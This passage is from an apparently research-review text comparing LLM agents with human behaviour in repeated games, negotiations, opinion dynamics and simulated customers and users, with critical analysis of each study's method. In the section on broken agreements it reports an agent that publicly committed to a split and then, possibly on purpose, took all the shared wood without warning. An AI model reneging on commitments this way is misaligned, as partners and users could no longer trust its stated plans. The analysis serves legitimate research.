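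On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, and the conversations in which it occurred lasted 9.6 turns. It tended to start late, when the context was longer and the parties were closing the deal, and either could be the cause.

Requiring agents to state their role in every reply cut the rate to 9%. This test included only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed the most, so comparing 9% with the overall averages would exaggerate the benefit.

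### Each model's own direction

To measure a partner's effect on an agent, researchers need to know how the agent would have changed without that partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared debates between two different models with debates between two copies of the same model. They used seven models and twenty controversial topics. In each 20-turn debate, one agent supported a statement and the other opposed it.

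Ko and Geiping converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. Debates between copies of the same model started out similar but moved toward a different region for each model, which they call an attractor. The same pattern appeared when both copies had a neutral role, so the debate format did not cause it. A change over a conversation may therefore reflect the model's own tendencies, although each copy was still responding to a partner.

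With a different model as partner, most agents ended up somewhere between their usual endpoint and the partner's. Suppose that model A ends at point a when it talks to a copy of itself, that B ends at b in the same way, and that A ends at m when it talks to B. The pull on A is

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A value of 0 means that A did not move toward B's endpoint, and 1 means it moved the whole way in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Every model moved farther to the side of the line from a to b than along it, so a mixed debate does not just average the two styles.

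Part of the pull is probably an artifact. Any random feature of the conversation that ended at a is likely to be missing from both m and b, so A will appear to have moved toward B even if B had no influence. The artifact is larger for models whose endpoints vary more from run to run, so it could make some models look easier to influence than others.

In a separate test that avoids this problem, another model rated the replies for traits such as flattery and comments about the conversation itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation most often, and its partners did so more than when they talked to copies of themselves. This is better evidence of influence, but some of the increase could be sensible, because a partner may be answering Claude's comments.

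The opinions of the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side the models had to argue, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive.

### Thirty rounds with and without company

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) added a condition in which agents worked alone, because even a copy of the same model is a conversation partner. Their main experiment used eight copies of Qwen3-122B, which had to divide a budget among five areas. Half received one briefing and half another. In the social condition, agents talked in pairs within their own group for 30 rounds.

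Each agent completed the BFI-10 before and after. This ten-item questionnaire measures five personality traits. The drift score is the sum of the absolute changes in the five trait scores. The table shows the averages for two budget problems.

| Condition | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Briefing and 30 rounds of writing alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
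| Briefing and 30 rounds of conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

The scores are above zero even without any rounds because the model samples its answers and the measure counts random changes in either direction. When the researchers had the model always choose its most likely answer, the briefing-only score fell to zero but the effect of conversation remained, so chance variation in the answers doesn't explain that effect.

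Conversation raised the score by about 0.92 over the briefing alone, or 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. Writing without a partner produced about three quarters of that increase, although the paper's title attributes the change to social interaction. The remaining differences of 0.230 and 0.200 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39).

The experiment had only eight social runs and five solo runs per problem, so it could have missed a modest social effect. Zheng and colleagues compared whole runs because agents that have talked to each other are not independent. The solo runs had the same number of model calls as the social runs but not the same amount of text, so length could also explain some of the remaining difference.

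An agent describes itself when it answers the questionnaire, and the history is evidence about the character it has been playing. After arguing about a budget for 30 rounds, it might reasonably rate itself as more outgoing, even though the topic gives it no obvious reason to change its personality. This would fit the idea that a model keeps writing as the same kind of author. The study doesn't show whether the changes in questionnaire answers affect what an agent does in other tasks.

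The effect also varied widely between models. Conversation raised the score by 1.65 and 1.29 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the two problems, but by only 0.11 and 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini. The experiment did not include a solo condition for these models.

### Opinions that converge without discussion

An agent's opinions can also change without a conversation partner. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) gave ten agents short personas and different initial positions on subsidies for electric vehicles. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the previous round's statements, wrote its own, and then answered a six-item survey that placed its opinion on a scale from −1 to 1. In the control condition, agents answered the same surveys with their own earlier opinions in the context, but didn't read or write statements.

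The initial standard deviation of opinions was 0.47 among agents whose personas leaned to one side without being fully committed. For Claude Opus 5, it fell to 0.16 after discussion and to 0.14 without any discussion, so the agents did not need to hear from or persuade each other to converge.

GPT-4.1 agents did the opposite. They moved apart without discussion, to a spread of 0.60, and closer together with it, to 0.34. Discussion seems to have reduced disagreement by 0.13 compared with the initial spread, but by 0.26 compared with the control without discussion.

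The researchers then used personas with strong convictions, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity. The table shows how far agents moved from their initial opinions on average, and how many stayed on their original side after discussion.

| Model | Movement with discussion | Movement without discussion | Same side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 100% |
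| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.17 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its original side, so Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe the committed personas as stable on their own. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still moved about half as far without discussion as with it.

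Some of the extra movement during discussion could be sensible updating, because the agents read arguments from both sides. However, all ten agents in a group used the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent people.

The control shows that repeated surveys alone don't account for the extra movement. But it removed writing as well as reading, so it doesn't isolate the influence of other agents. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, writing alone changed an agent's answers. A third condition, in which agents wrote statements but never read anyone else's, would show how much of the extra movement came from the other agents.

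## Repeated games played by agents and by people

Simple games make it easier to compare agents with people because both can play the same rounds for the same payoffs. In the public goods game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, what is best for one player conflicts with what is best for the group. People also change how they play both games over repeated rounds.

### What people do over the rounds

In a typical public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens on each token given, while the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. But if three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything, the fourth ends with 44 and the others with 24.

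Game theorists often solve a game with a known last round by backward induction. In the last round, a selfish player gives nothing, because the others have no later round in which to return the favor. Everyone can foresee this, so giving in the second-to-last round is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

People play differently. They typically start such games by giving about half of their tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses data from an experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, in which 96 people in St. Gallen played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, to only about 3 tokens in the last round.

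One explanation is conditional cooperation, in which people give more when others give more but don't fully match them. In earlier work that Teo cites, conditional cooperators gave 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the others gave on average. Suppose every player gives 1 token plus 0.6 times the others' average in the previous round. Contributions that start at 10 then fall to 7, 5.2 and 4.1, and eventually settle at 2.5. These players haven't drifted, because they follow the same rule throughout and give less only in response to others giving less.

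In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites experiments in which human cooperation declines during repeated games with a known end and typically reaches 10% to 20% in the last round.

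Cooperation also depends on whether players keep the same partner. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, use human data from 100-round games. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed.

### Contributions that do not fall

Teo ran the St. Gallen game with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The experiment covered 360 combinations of model size, sampling randomness, numerical precision, type of training and prompt wording. For each combination, 24 groups of four agents played ten rounds, and each prompt listed the contributions from all earlier rounds. Average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

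The gap between agents and people therefore changed by 1.04 to 1.15 tokens per round. People's declining contributions account for 0.91 tokens of this change, or about 79% to 88%. In the last round, models trained to follow instructions gave between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens under a neutral prompt, while people gave about 3.

Teo concludes that the agents choose a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and then keep to it without revising their beliefs about the other players. The flat contributions are good evidence that the agents don't reproduce the human decline, but weaker evidence that they ignore what others do. When Teo told the largest model how much the others would give and asked for its own contribution, the model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, much as people do. The 7B model gave 0.25 to 0.34 more, and the 1.5B model 0.12 to 0.23.

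A player with such a rule can also give more over time. If every player gives 5 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, contributions that start at 10 rise to 11 and eventually settle at 12.5. The agents also played with copies of themselves that kept giving, while people saw their partners give less and less. A fairer test would show agents the recorded contributions of a human group. If the agents still didn't cut their own contributions, they would be responding to falling contributions differently from people.

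### Level-k reasoning

Teo interprets these results with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps they reason about one another. A level-0 player doesn't reason strategically. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

The standard example is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick 50 on average, level-1 players pick 33, level-2 players pick 22 and level-3 players pick 15. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0. People's first guesses average about 37 and spread over several levels. Each Qwen model instead concentrated on one or two numbers. Larger models generally picked lower numbers, but the 3B model didn't fit this pattern, and the 32B model picked 44.4 at every temperature.

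The beauty contest had only one round, so it can't show whether a model's level changes during a game. Level-k theory also fits the public goods game poorly. Keeping every token is the best response whatever the others do, so a selfish player at level 1 or above should contribute nothing. Teo therefore uses the strength of conditional cooperation as a measure of reasoning depth, but a player who matches other people's contributions may do so out of fairness rather than deeper reasoning.

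An earlier paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), proposes that people's choices in a game are the textbook solution plus a correction caused by their limited ability to compute. According to the paper, language models lack this correction in well-known games because they learned the solutions from their training text. They should therefore contribute nothing in the public goods game, but the Qwen models contributed far more than that. The paper's own survey of earlier experiments includes another counterexample. The textbook solution to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

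### When players can punish each other

Changing the rules can also reverse the gap between agents and people. In another version of the St. Gallen game, players could punish someone by paying one token to take three from them. With this option, people gave about 15 tokens in the last round instead of 3, while the Qwen agents gave 7.5 to 13.6, slightly less than without it. The agents were therefore more generous than people without punishment and less generous with it, mainly because people responded to the threat of punishment and the agents did not. Teo's program sometimes failed to read an agent's punishment decision and recorded it as zero, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

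In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), players chose each round between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, and each saw its own history from the last five rounds. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B became more cooperative, while contributions by o1-mini eventually fell to zero. At low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini gave roughly the same amount throughout. Contributions by o1-preview and by o3-mini at its high setting rose and fell, but each of these had only one run.

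o1-mini's contributions decline much as people's do in an ordinary public goods game. But in the human experiment on which this version is based, people increasingly joined the group with sanctions, where contributions came close to the maximum. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare agents with people mainly by average contribution, which was 18.7 tokens for Llama-3.3-70B, 18.3 for people and 5.4 for o1-mini. These averages don't show when the gap between o1-mini and people opened.

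The paper concludes that reasoning models tend to become free riders, who benefit from the pot without contributing much. The evidence is mixed. At its medium setting, o3-mini always gave more than five tokens, while o1-mini gave five or fewer 69% of the time. All of these models are now old.

### Cooperation among neighbors

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with several neighbors at once. In each round, a player either cooperated with all neighbors or defected against all of them. For each pair of neighbors, both players earned 7 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 points and the other player earned nothing. There were two networks, a regular lattice of 625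 players with about four neighbors each and a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbors each.

The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice, which cooperated at very different rates. They chose a Llama 4 model for the main analysis because it came closest to the human average. Its match with people on the lattice therefore partly reflects this choice, and the second network is a better test. Cooperation among these agents fell early and then leveled off, as it did among people. The gap between the two curves was smaller in later rounds than in early ones.

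The similarity didn't extend to individual players, as the table shows.

| Network | Average cooperation, people | Average cooperation, agents | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Varied number of neighbors | 40.5% | 31.4% | 0.158 | 0.148 |

The standard deviation measures how much players differ in their overall rate of cooperation. On the lattice, the agents differed from one another hardly more than identical players would by chance. If every player cooperated independently with probability 0.291 in each of 50 rounds, chance would give a standard deviation of about 0.064. Agents differed more on the other network, perhaps because some had more neighbors than others. In a version of the lattice game that changed everyone's neighbors each round, the standard deviation was only 0.047 for agents, compared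 with 0.209 for people.

Agents and people also responded differently to their neighbors. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had just cooperated, but on the lattice, agents that had just defected were less likely to. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again differed from the human probability by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but the agents' responses to their neighbors still differed from people's.

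The early fall in the agents' cooperation is not evidence of drift from accumulated context, because each prompt after the first round described only the previous round. Agents following a fixed rule could produce the same fall by reacting to neighbors who had just defected. The prompts may also have contributed, since in the published templates the first prompt explains the payoffs and points out that two cooperators earn more than two defectors, while later prompts list only the latest choices and earnings. Running the same agents with their full history and the payoff rules in every prompt would show whether the accumulated history changes their behavior.

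### A hundred rounds with one partner

Gao and Raffo did include the full history when agents kept the same partner. They tested five small open models in games of 100 rounds. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, so any change in the gap between its behavior and people's came from the people. Its opponent also cooperated throughout, so the history never contained a defection that might have changed Qwen's behavior. Gemma and Falcon were almost as constant.

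Llama 3.1 8B cooperated considerably more than people for most of the game but ended near the human rate. Phi Mini cooperated only 28% of the time with a fixed partner, about half the human rate, and came close to the human rate only between rounds 10 and 20. With changing partners, it cooperated 50% of the time, while people cooperated much less than they did with fixed partners. The prompt told the models that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to compute the best strategy, so the results may not show how they play by default.

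*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested a model and people against an opponent that changed strategy in the middle of the game. This could have shown whether a long history slows adaptation, but the reported results conflict. The paper's table gives an average recovery time of 3.7 rounds for the model and 5.4 for people, while the introduction describes the model as slower. Only ten people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

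### Learning an opponent's pattern

In rock-paper-scissors, declining performance is easier to interpret, because an opponent can follow the same pattern throughout the game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people in games of 300 rounds. The 15 opponents were simple programs. Some followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten the player's last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to exploit them.

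Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 learned to beat the fixed rules sooner than people did, but people eventually reached a similar win rate. Averages over all 300 rounds would show only that these models won more often.

GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, won less often as the game went on. This is the best candidate for drift among the game studies. Its opponent was a program with a fixed rule, so a strategy that worked in round 50 would still work in round 250, and the model had no good reason to abandon it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't make good use of a long history. But that history included its own earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning could also explain the decline. Rerunning late rounds with the model's earlier poor moves replaced by good ones would help distinguish these explanations.

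The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The program for people tracked how often the opponent had chosen each move. The programs for the Gemini models also tracked which move the opponent tended to play after each of its previous moves, and the one for GPT-5.1 tracked longer patterns. This could explain why these models won more often, but a program can predict a player's moves without choosing them the way the player does.

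All the programs, including the one for people, described level-1 players, who predict the opponent's next move without considering that the opponent might also be predicting theirs. So in this game, people and the stronger models reasoned at the same level and differed mainly in how much information they tracked about the opponent.

### Do agents defect in the last round?

Teo and Affonso appear to disagree about whether agents defect when a game is about to end. In Teo's public goods game, the 32B Qwen model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end than when it specified ten rounds, so models of this size can respond to a game's length. But when told it was the final round, the model still gave its usual amount at every temperature but one.

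Affonso tested 25 models, mostly in games of ten rounds, with the full history in the prompt. In the cooperation games, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games, the models behaved very differently from one another at the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% through round 9, then never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 99% to 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% in every round.

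Teo writes that Affonso's models switched to defection in the last round, and suggests that the Qwen models were too small to reason backward from the end. The Gemini 3 models did defect in the last round, but Claude Opus 4.6 didn't do so consistently. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than Qwen 2.5 32B.

The experiments also differ in ways that could affect the results. Affonso's prompts gave the current round number and the total. The prompt that Teo published for the final-round test describes a game of ten rounds, lists only two earlier rounds and then announces the last one, which may have made it unclear whether the game was ending. Teo's agents also played with copies of themselves, while Affonso's strongest models faced programs with fixed strategies and played each one only once per game. Running the same models with the same prompts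 and partners would settle the disagreement.

Neither result shows drift. Gemini's sudden defection is a response to the other player no longer being able to retaliate. The fall in Claude's cooperation could come from a constant rule. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If opponents cooperated in round 9 of about 59% of games, these rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round 10. The 59% figure is plausible because some of the programs Claude faced defected often or always.

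### Which side moved

The table sorts the results by whether the human gap changed over the rounds and which side caused the change.

| Game and study | Models | History shown | Gap over the rounds | Which side moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, Teo | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 32B | All earlier rounds | Grew | Mostly people, who gave less |
| Public goods with a choice of group, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Nine models and settings, including GPT-4o and o1-mini | Last five rounds | Unknown | Some agents changed, but the human comparison uses averages |
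| Prisoner's Dilemma on networks, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Llama 4 | Previous round only | Shrank | Both, with an early fall in cooperation |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed partner, Gao and Raffo | Llama 3.1 8B | All earlier rounds | Shrank near the end | Unclear |
| Rock-paper-scissors, Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.1 | Growing record | Grew, then shrank | The models improved first, then people caught up |
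| Rock-paper-scissors, Wang and colleagues | GPT OSS 120B | Growing record | Grew | Both, as the model got worse and people improved |
| Ten-round cooperation games, Affonso | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro | All earlier rounds | Unknown | Agents changed, but the human comparison covers only the last round |

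## Negotiations and simulated people compared with human data

Comparing agents with people round by round is harder in a negotiation than in a public goods game, where players face the same choice every round. In a negotiation, each offer responds to the last one, and either side can end the talks. Most researchers therefore compare whole negotiations, which can make it unclear when the agents started to behave differently from people.

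### Anger and strategy in a dispute

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 disputes between people with 250 simulated disputes for each of four models. The people played a buyer and a seller. In the story, the buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The two have posted angry reviews of each other and have to agree on a refund, the reviews and apologies. The agents received the same story, with personalities and priorities drawn to match those of the human participants.

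A small model trained to recognize emotions scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 sorted the statements by strategy, such as stating facts, making proposals, appealing to rules and making threats. The strategy gap in the table measures how far a model's mix of strategies was from the human mix, where 0 is best.

| | Average anger | Strategy gap | Average rounds | Ended in a walkout |
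|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | | 5.5 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.103 | 6.6 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.125 | 8.3 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.102 | 11.6 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.018 | 7.3 | 0% |

All four models expressed more anger than people did. Claude expressed the most, although its mix of strategies was the most similar to people's. But the anger scores may be unreliable for individual messages. In one published dispute, a buyer's message scores 0.87 for anger even though it thanks the seller for offering to remove a review and politely asks for an apology.

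Every message had a score, but the paper reports only averages over whole disputes. An agent that is always 0.2 angrier than people has the same average gap as one that starts level with them and steadily rises to 0.4 angrier. The paper also compares the shapes of the anger curves, but its method stretches them in time to line them up, so it can match an early outburst with a late one.

For Claude, the gap probably didn't start at zero. A gap that grew steadily from zero would have to reach about 0.73 by the end to average 0.37, which is unlikely for a model that almost always reached a deal. In the one Claude dispute that the paper prints in full, anger starts at 0.93 and falls to 0.10 just before the deal.

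Kwon and colleagues also found that the agents' anger curves varied less from one dispute to the next than people's did, though GPT-4.1 and Claude varied more than the other two models. This makes the paper's gap scores for strategy and for the shape of the anger curves harder to interpret. Each score is the difference between the average distance between two human disputes and the average distance between a human dispute and a simulated one. Suppose people's scores on some trait have a variance of 1, so the squared difference between two random people averages 2. If all agents are identical and score one standard deviation above the human average, the squared difference between an agent and a person also averages 2. The gap is then zero, even though the agents have the wrong average and don't vary. Claude's low strategy gap could therefore partly reflect errors that cancel out.

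Plotting the gap for each round would not fully solve the problem, because disputes end at different times. The average Gemini dispute lasted more than twice as long as the average human one, so there is almost no human data to compare with its later rounds. The few people still arguing by then would also be unrepresentative. If calm pairs settle early, average anger among the remaining pairs rises even if nobody gets angrier.

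### Similar gains from different offers

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other color. Players gain by trading chips they value less for chips they value more. They take turns proposing a trade, such as four red chips for three blue ones, until each has made three proposals.

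The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game, estimate what chips are worth to the other players, update these estimates after every acceptance or refusal, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

The table shows results for the game with three colors. The first column gives the group's total gain as a share of the most it could have gained, and the other two describe the average accepted offer.

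| Players | Share of possible gain | Proposer's gain | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o gained about the same in total, but they traded differently. People mostly proposed trading roughly equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o gave away many chips for a small gain. This barely reduced GPT-4o's total gain because its partners were copies of itself and made equally generous offers. It would probably have done much worse against the Bayesian agents, but the researchers didn't mix the groups.

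These agents sometimes varied more than people. The ratio of chips given to chips received had a standard deviation of 0.95 in GPT-4o's accepted offers and 0.39 in people's. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are from 2024, so the exact numbers may not hold for current agents.

Qian and colleagues plot the total gain after each of the nine proposals for both people and agents. This gives a human baseline at every step, which is rare in research on negotiation. However, a running total can make a constant difference look like drift. The totals for people and for Gemini both rose roughly in a straight line, by about 6.6% of the maximum per proposal for people and about 4.7% for Gemini. At those rates, the gap would widen from 2 percentage points after the first proposal to 17 after the ninth, even if neither changed its behavior.

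The offers themselves would be better evidence, but the paper pools them over the whole game, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o became more generous as the game went on.

Any such change would also need careful interpretation, because early trades limit later ones. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by giving up nine of ten red chips. The next proposal would have been worth $2.00, but it required ten red chips. A player who turns down a good offer because they lack the chips has not drifted.

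### Broken agreements and shorter replies

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) looked for changes within a series of negotiations. Pairs of agents played 720 four-round games, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every combination. The two agents share a limited supply of materials such as wood, stone and gold, and each has private projects that need particular amounts of them. In each round, the agents each send up to five messages, then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any material, both get nothing.

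The researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone with all the information, but the pairs still asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds. According to a judge model, an agent publicly committed to a plan and then did something else without warning in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds in which the pair asked for too much. The judge agreed fairly well on these labels with human annotators, who checked only 40 rounds.

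In one case, an agent proposed to take eight units of wood and leave two for its partner, who accepted. The agent then recalculated its purchase from scratch and bought all ten. This is the reverse of own-history deference, because the agent gave its earlier statement too little weight. It may also have broken the agreement on purpose, since ten units would have let it run its best project twice. Yao and colleagues don't report how often agents broke agreements in each round, so the result doesn't show whether they became less reliable over a game.

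The paper reports that replies and private reasoning got shorter in later rounds, but gives no figures for individual rounds. The agents may have put in less effort, or had less left to explain. In half of the games, the agents received new projects every round. If replies got just as short in those games, familiarity with the projects couldn't be the reason.

Another comparison is closer to a test of drift. Some pairs of agents settled on a split that was valid but not the best available. They repeated this split exactly in 40.7% of cases when both agents kept their history, but in only 15.9% when one agent's context was cleared after every round. Part of this difference is expected, because an agent that can't remember a split can repeat it only by coincidence.

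The history also helped some pairs of agents. When it was cleared, GPT-5 mini pairs reached the best joint result 6.3 percentage points less often, and Qwen pairs 7.7 points less often. Claude pairs did slightly better without it. After a purchase that left both agents with nothing, they repeated it in only 0.6% of cases, so they were not simply copying their last move.

No people played this game, so it is unknown whether human pairs would keep their agreements more often or shorten their messages as much.

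### Offers that change direction

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer that lowered its offers even as the seller lowered its price. GPT-4o mini played the buyer, with a budget of $500 for a camera, and Gemini 1.5 Pro played the seller. The buyer offered $480, then $475, then $450, while the seller came down from $550 to $515 and then $500. When the seller refused to go lower, the buyer returned to $480, and the seller accepted.

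Oh and colleagues call such reversals atypical of people, whose offers generally move toward a settlement. Their evidence is a single transcript, and they don't measure how often people or agents make them. The people in the study judged conversations between agents and did not negotiate themselves.

The reversal is also weak evidence of drift, because a buyer with a fixed strategy could have made all four offers. Each time the seller lowered its price, the buyer had some reason to expect a further cut, and the seller's refusal gave it a reason to offer more. The buyer was not simply continuing its own series of offers, since the next one would then have been below $450.

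In the same paper, three Gemini models bought the same camera from a seller that opened at either $550 or $520. They paid between $5 and $15 less on average when the seller opened at $520. Two sets of negotiations can therefore end differently because of how they began, even if the agents behave the same way throughout.

### Simulated customers

Developers often test customer service agents on simulated customers because paying people to play the customer is slow and expensive. If the simulated customers behave unlike real ones, the tests can be misleading. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The people and 31 simulators dealt with the same service agent.

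The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern the customer's behavior, one the service agent's success rate, and one the customer's ratings of the service. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7.

Simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They tended to give all their information early, while people revealed it bit by bit. When the service agent made a mistake, simulated customers quietly tried something else instead of pushing back as people did. As a result, the service agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. One reason may be that models do much worse when they receive a task in pieces, as Laban and colleagues found in their experiments.

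These results are averages over whole conversations, but some of the differences must appear early. A customer who gives every detail in the first message already differs from one who just asks for help with a booking. Others can't appear until later, so a simulator that never complains may look human until the service agent makes its first mistake. A plot of complaints by turn would then show a growing gap between the simulator and people, although the simulator would have reacted the same way to a mistake in the first turn.

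A simulator can also be steady without being realistic. The simulated customers that Dongre and colleagues tested drifted little, but they could have been unlike real people from the first message.

The behavioral scores in Zhou and colleagues also compare averages. If half of the people complained twice and the other half never complained, a simulator whose customers each complained once would score 100 for complaints.

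### Simulated users of chatbots

Mehri, Laban and colleagues measured variety more directly in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026). They took real conversations about coding and writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a model summarize what each user wanted. Each of 24 simulators then played a user with that goal.

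Another model described each user's behavior, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

Two matched samples of real users differed by 0.028 on coding. The closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, about nine times as much. The gap was larger on writing, where Gemini differed from real users by 0.466 and the two samples of real users differed by 0.020. Most simulators behaved much like one another. A mixture of two that behaved differently was closer to real users than either was alone.

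Part of the gap may come from the method. The simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, while the real users had talked to earlier assistants and may have been reacting to different answers. The simulators also received, before the first message, a goal drawn from the entire real conversation, including details the person may have worked out only along the way. The simulated users may therefore not change during the conversation as people do.

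Assistant training probably accounts for some of the gap. In a preliminary test on writing, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B was closer to real users than the version trained further to be an assistant. Because this training happens before the conversation, the part of the gap it causes would be present from the start.

The two simulation studies differ on which simulators are realistic. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, was among the closest to real users on coding, with a divergence of 0.247, but it scored only 46.9 on the index used by Zhou and colleagues. A simulator that suits one task may therefore be a poor choice for another.

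### How early the gap appears

The evidence suggests that much of the gap between language model agents and people in negotiation and simulation is present from the start, but not what percentage. Only Qian and colleagues report human results for each step, as running totals. Kwon and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Mehri and colleagues report gaps for whole conversations. The other two negotiation studies have no human negotiators for comparison.

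The main argument for an early gap is that the differences these studies found don't need a long history to develop. They include a habit of giving complete information, a uniform style and the effects of assistant training. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) provides similar evidence from agents with assigned values. Nearly half of them missed those values from the outset, and fewer than 7% drifted substantially later. However, the study compares agents with their assigned values, so it doesn't measure the gap between agents and people.

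Some changes do come later. In the "Echoing" experiments, customer agents typically negotiated for several turns before they abandoned their role. A rare change can matter more than a common initial difference if it leads an agent to accept a bad deal.

How to fix a gap between agents and people depends on when it appears. Restating an agent's instructions may undo drift by returning the agent to its round 1 behavior. If that behavior was already unlike a person's, restating the instructions is unlikely to help, and developers need a different prompt, different training or a mixture of models.

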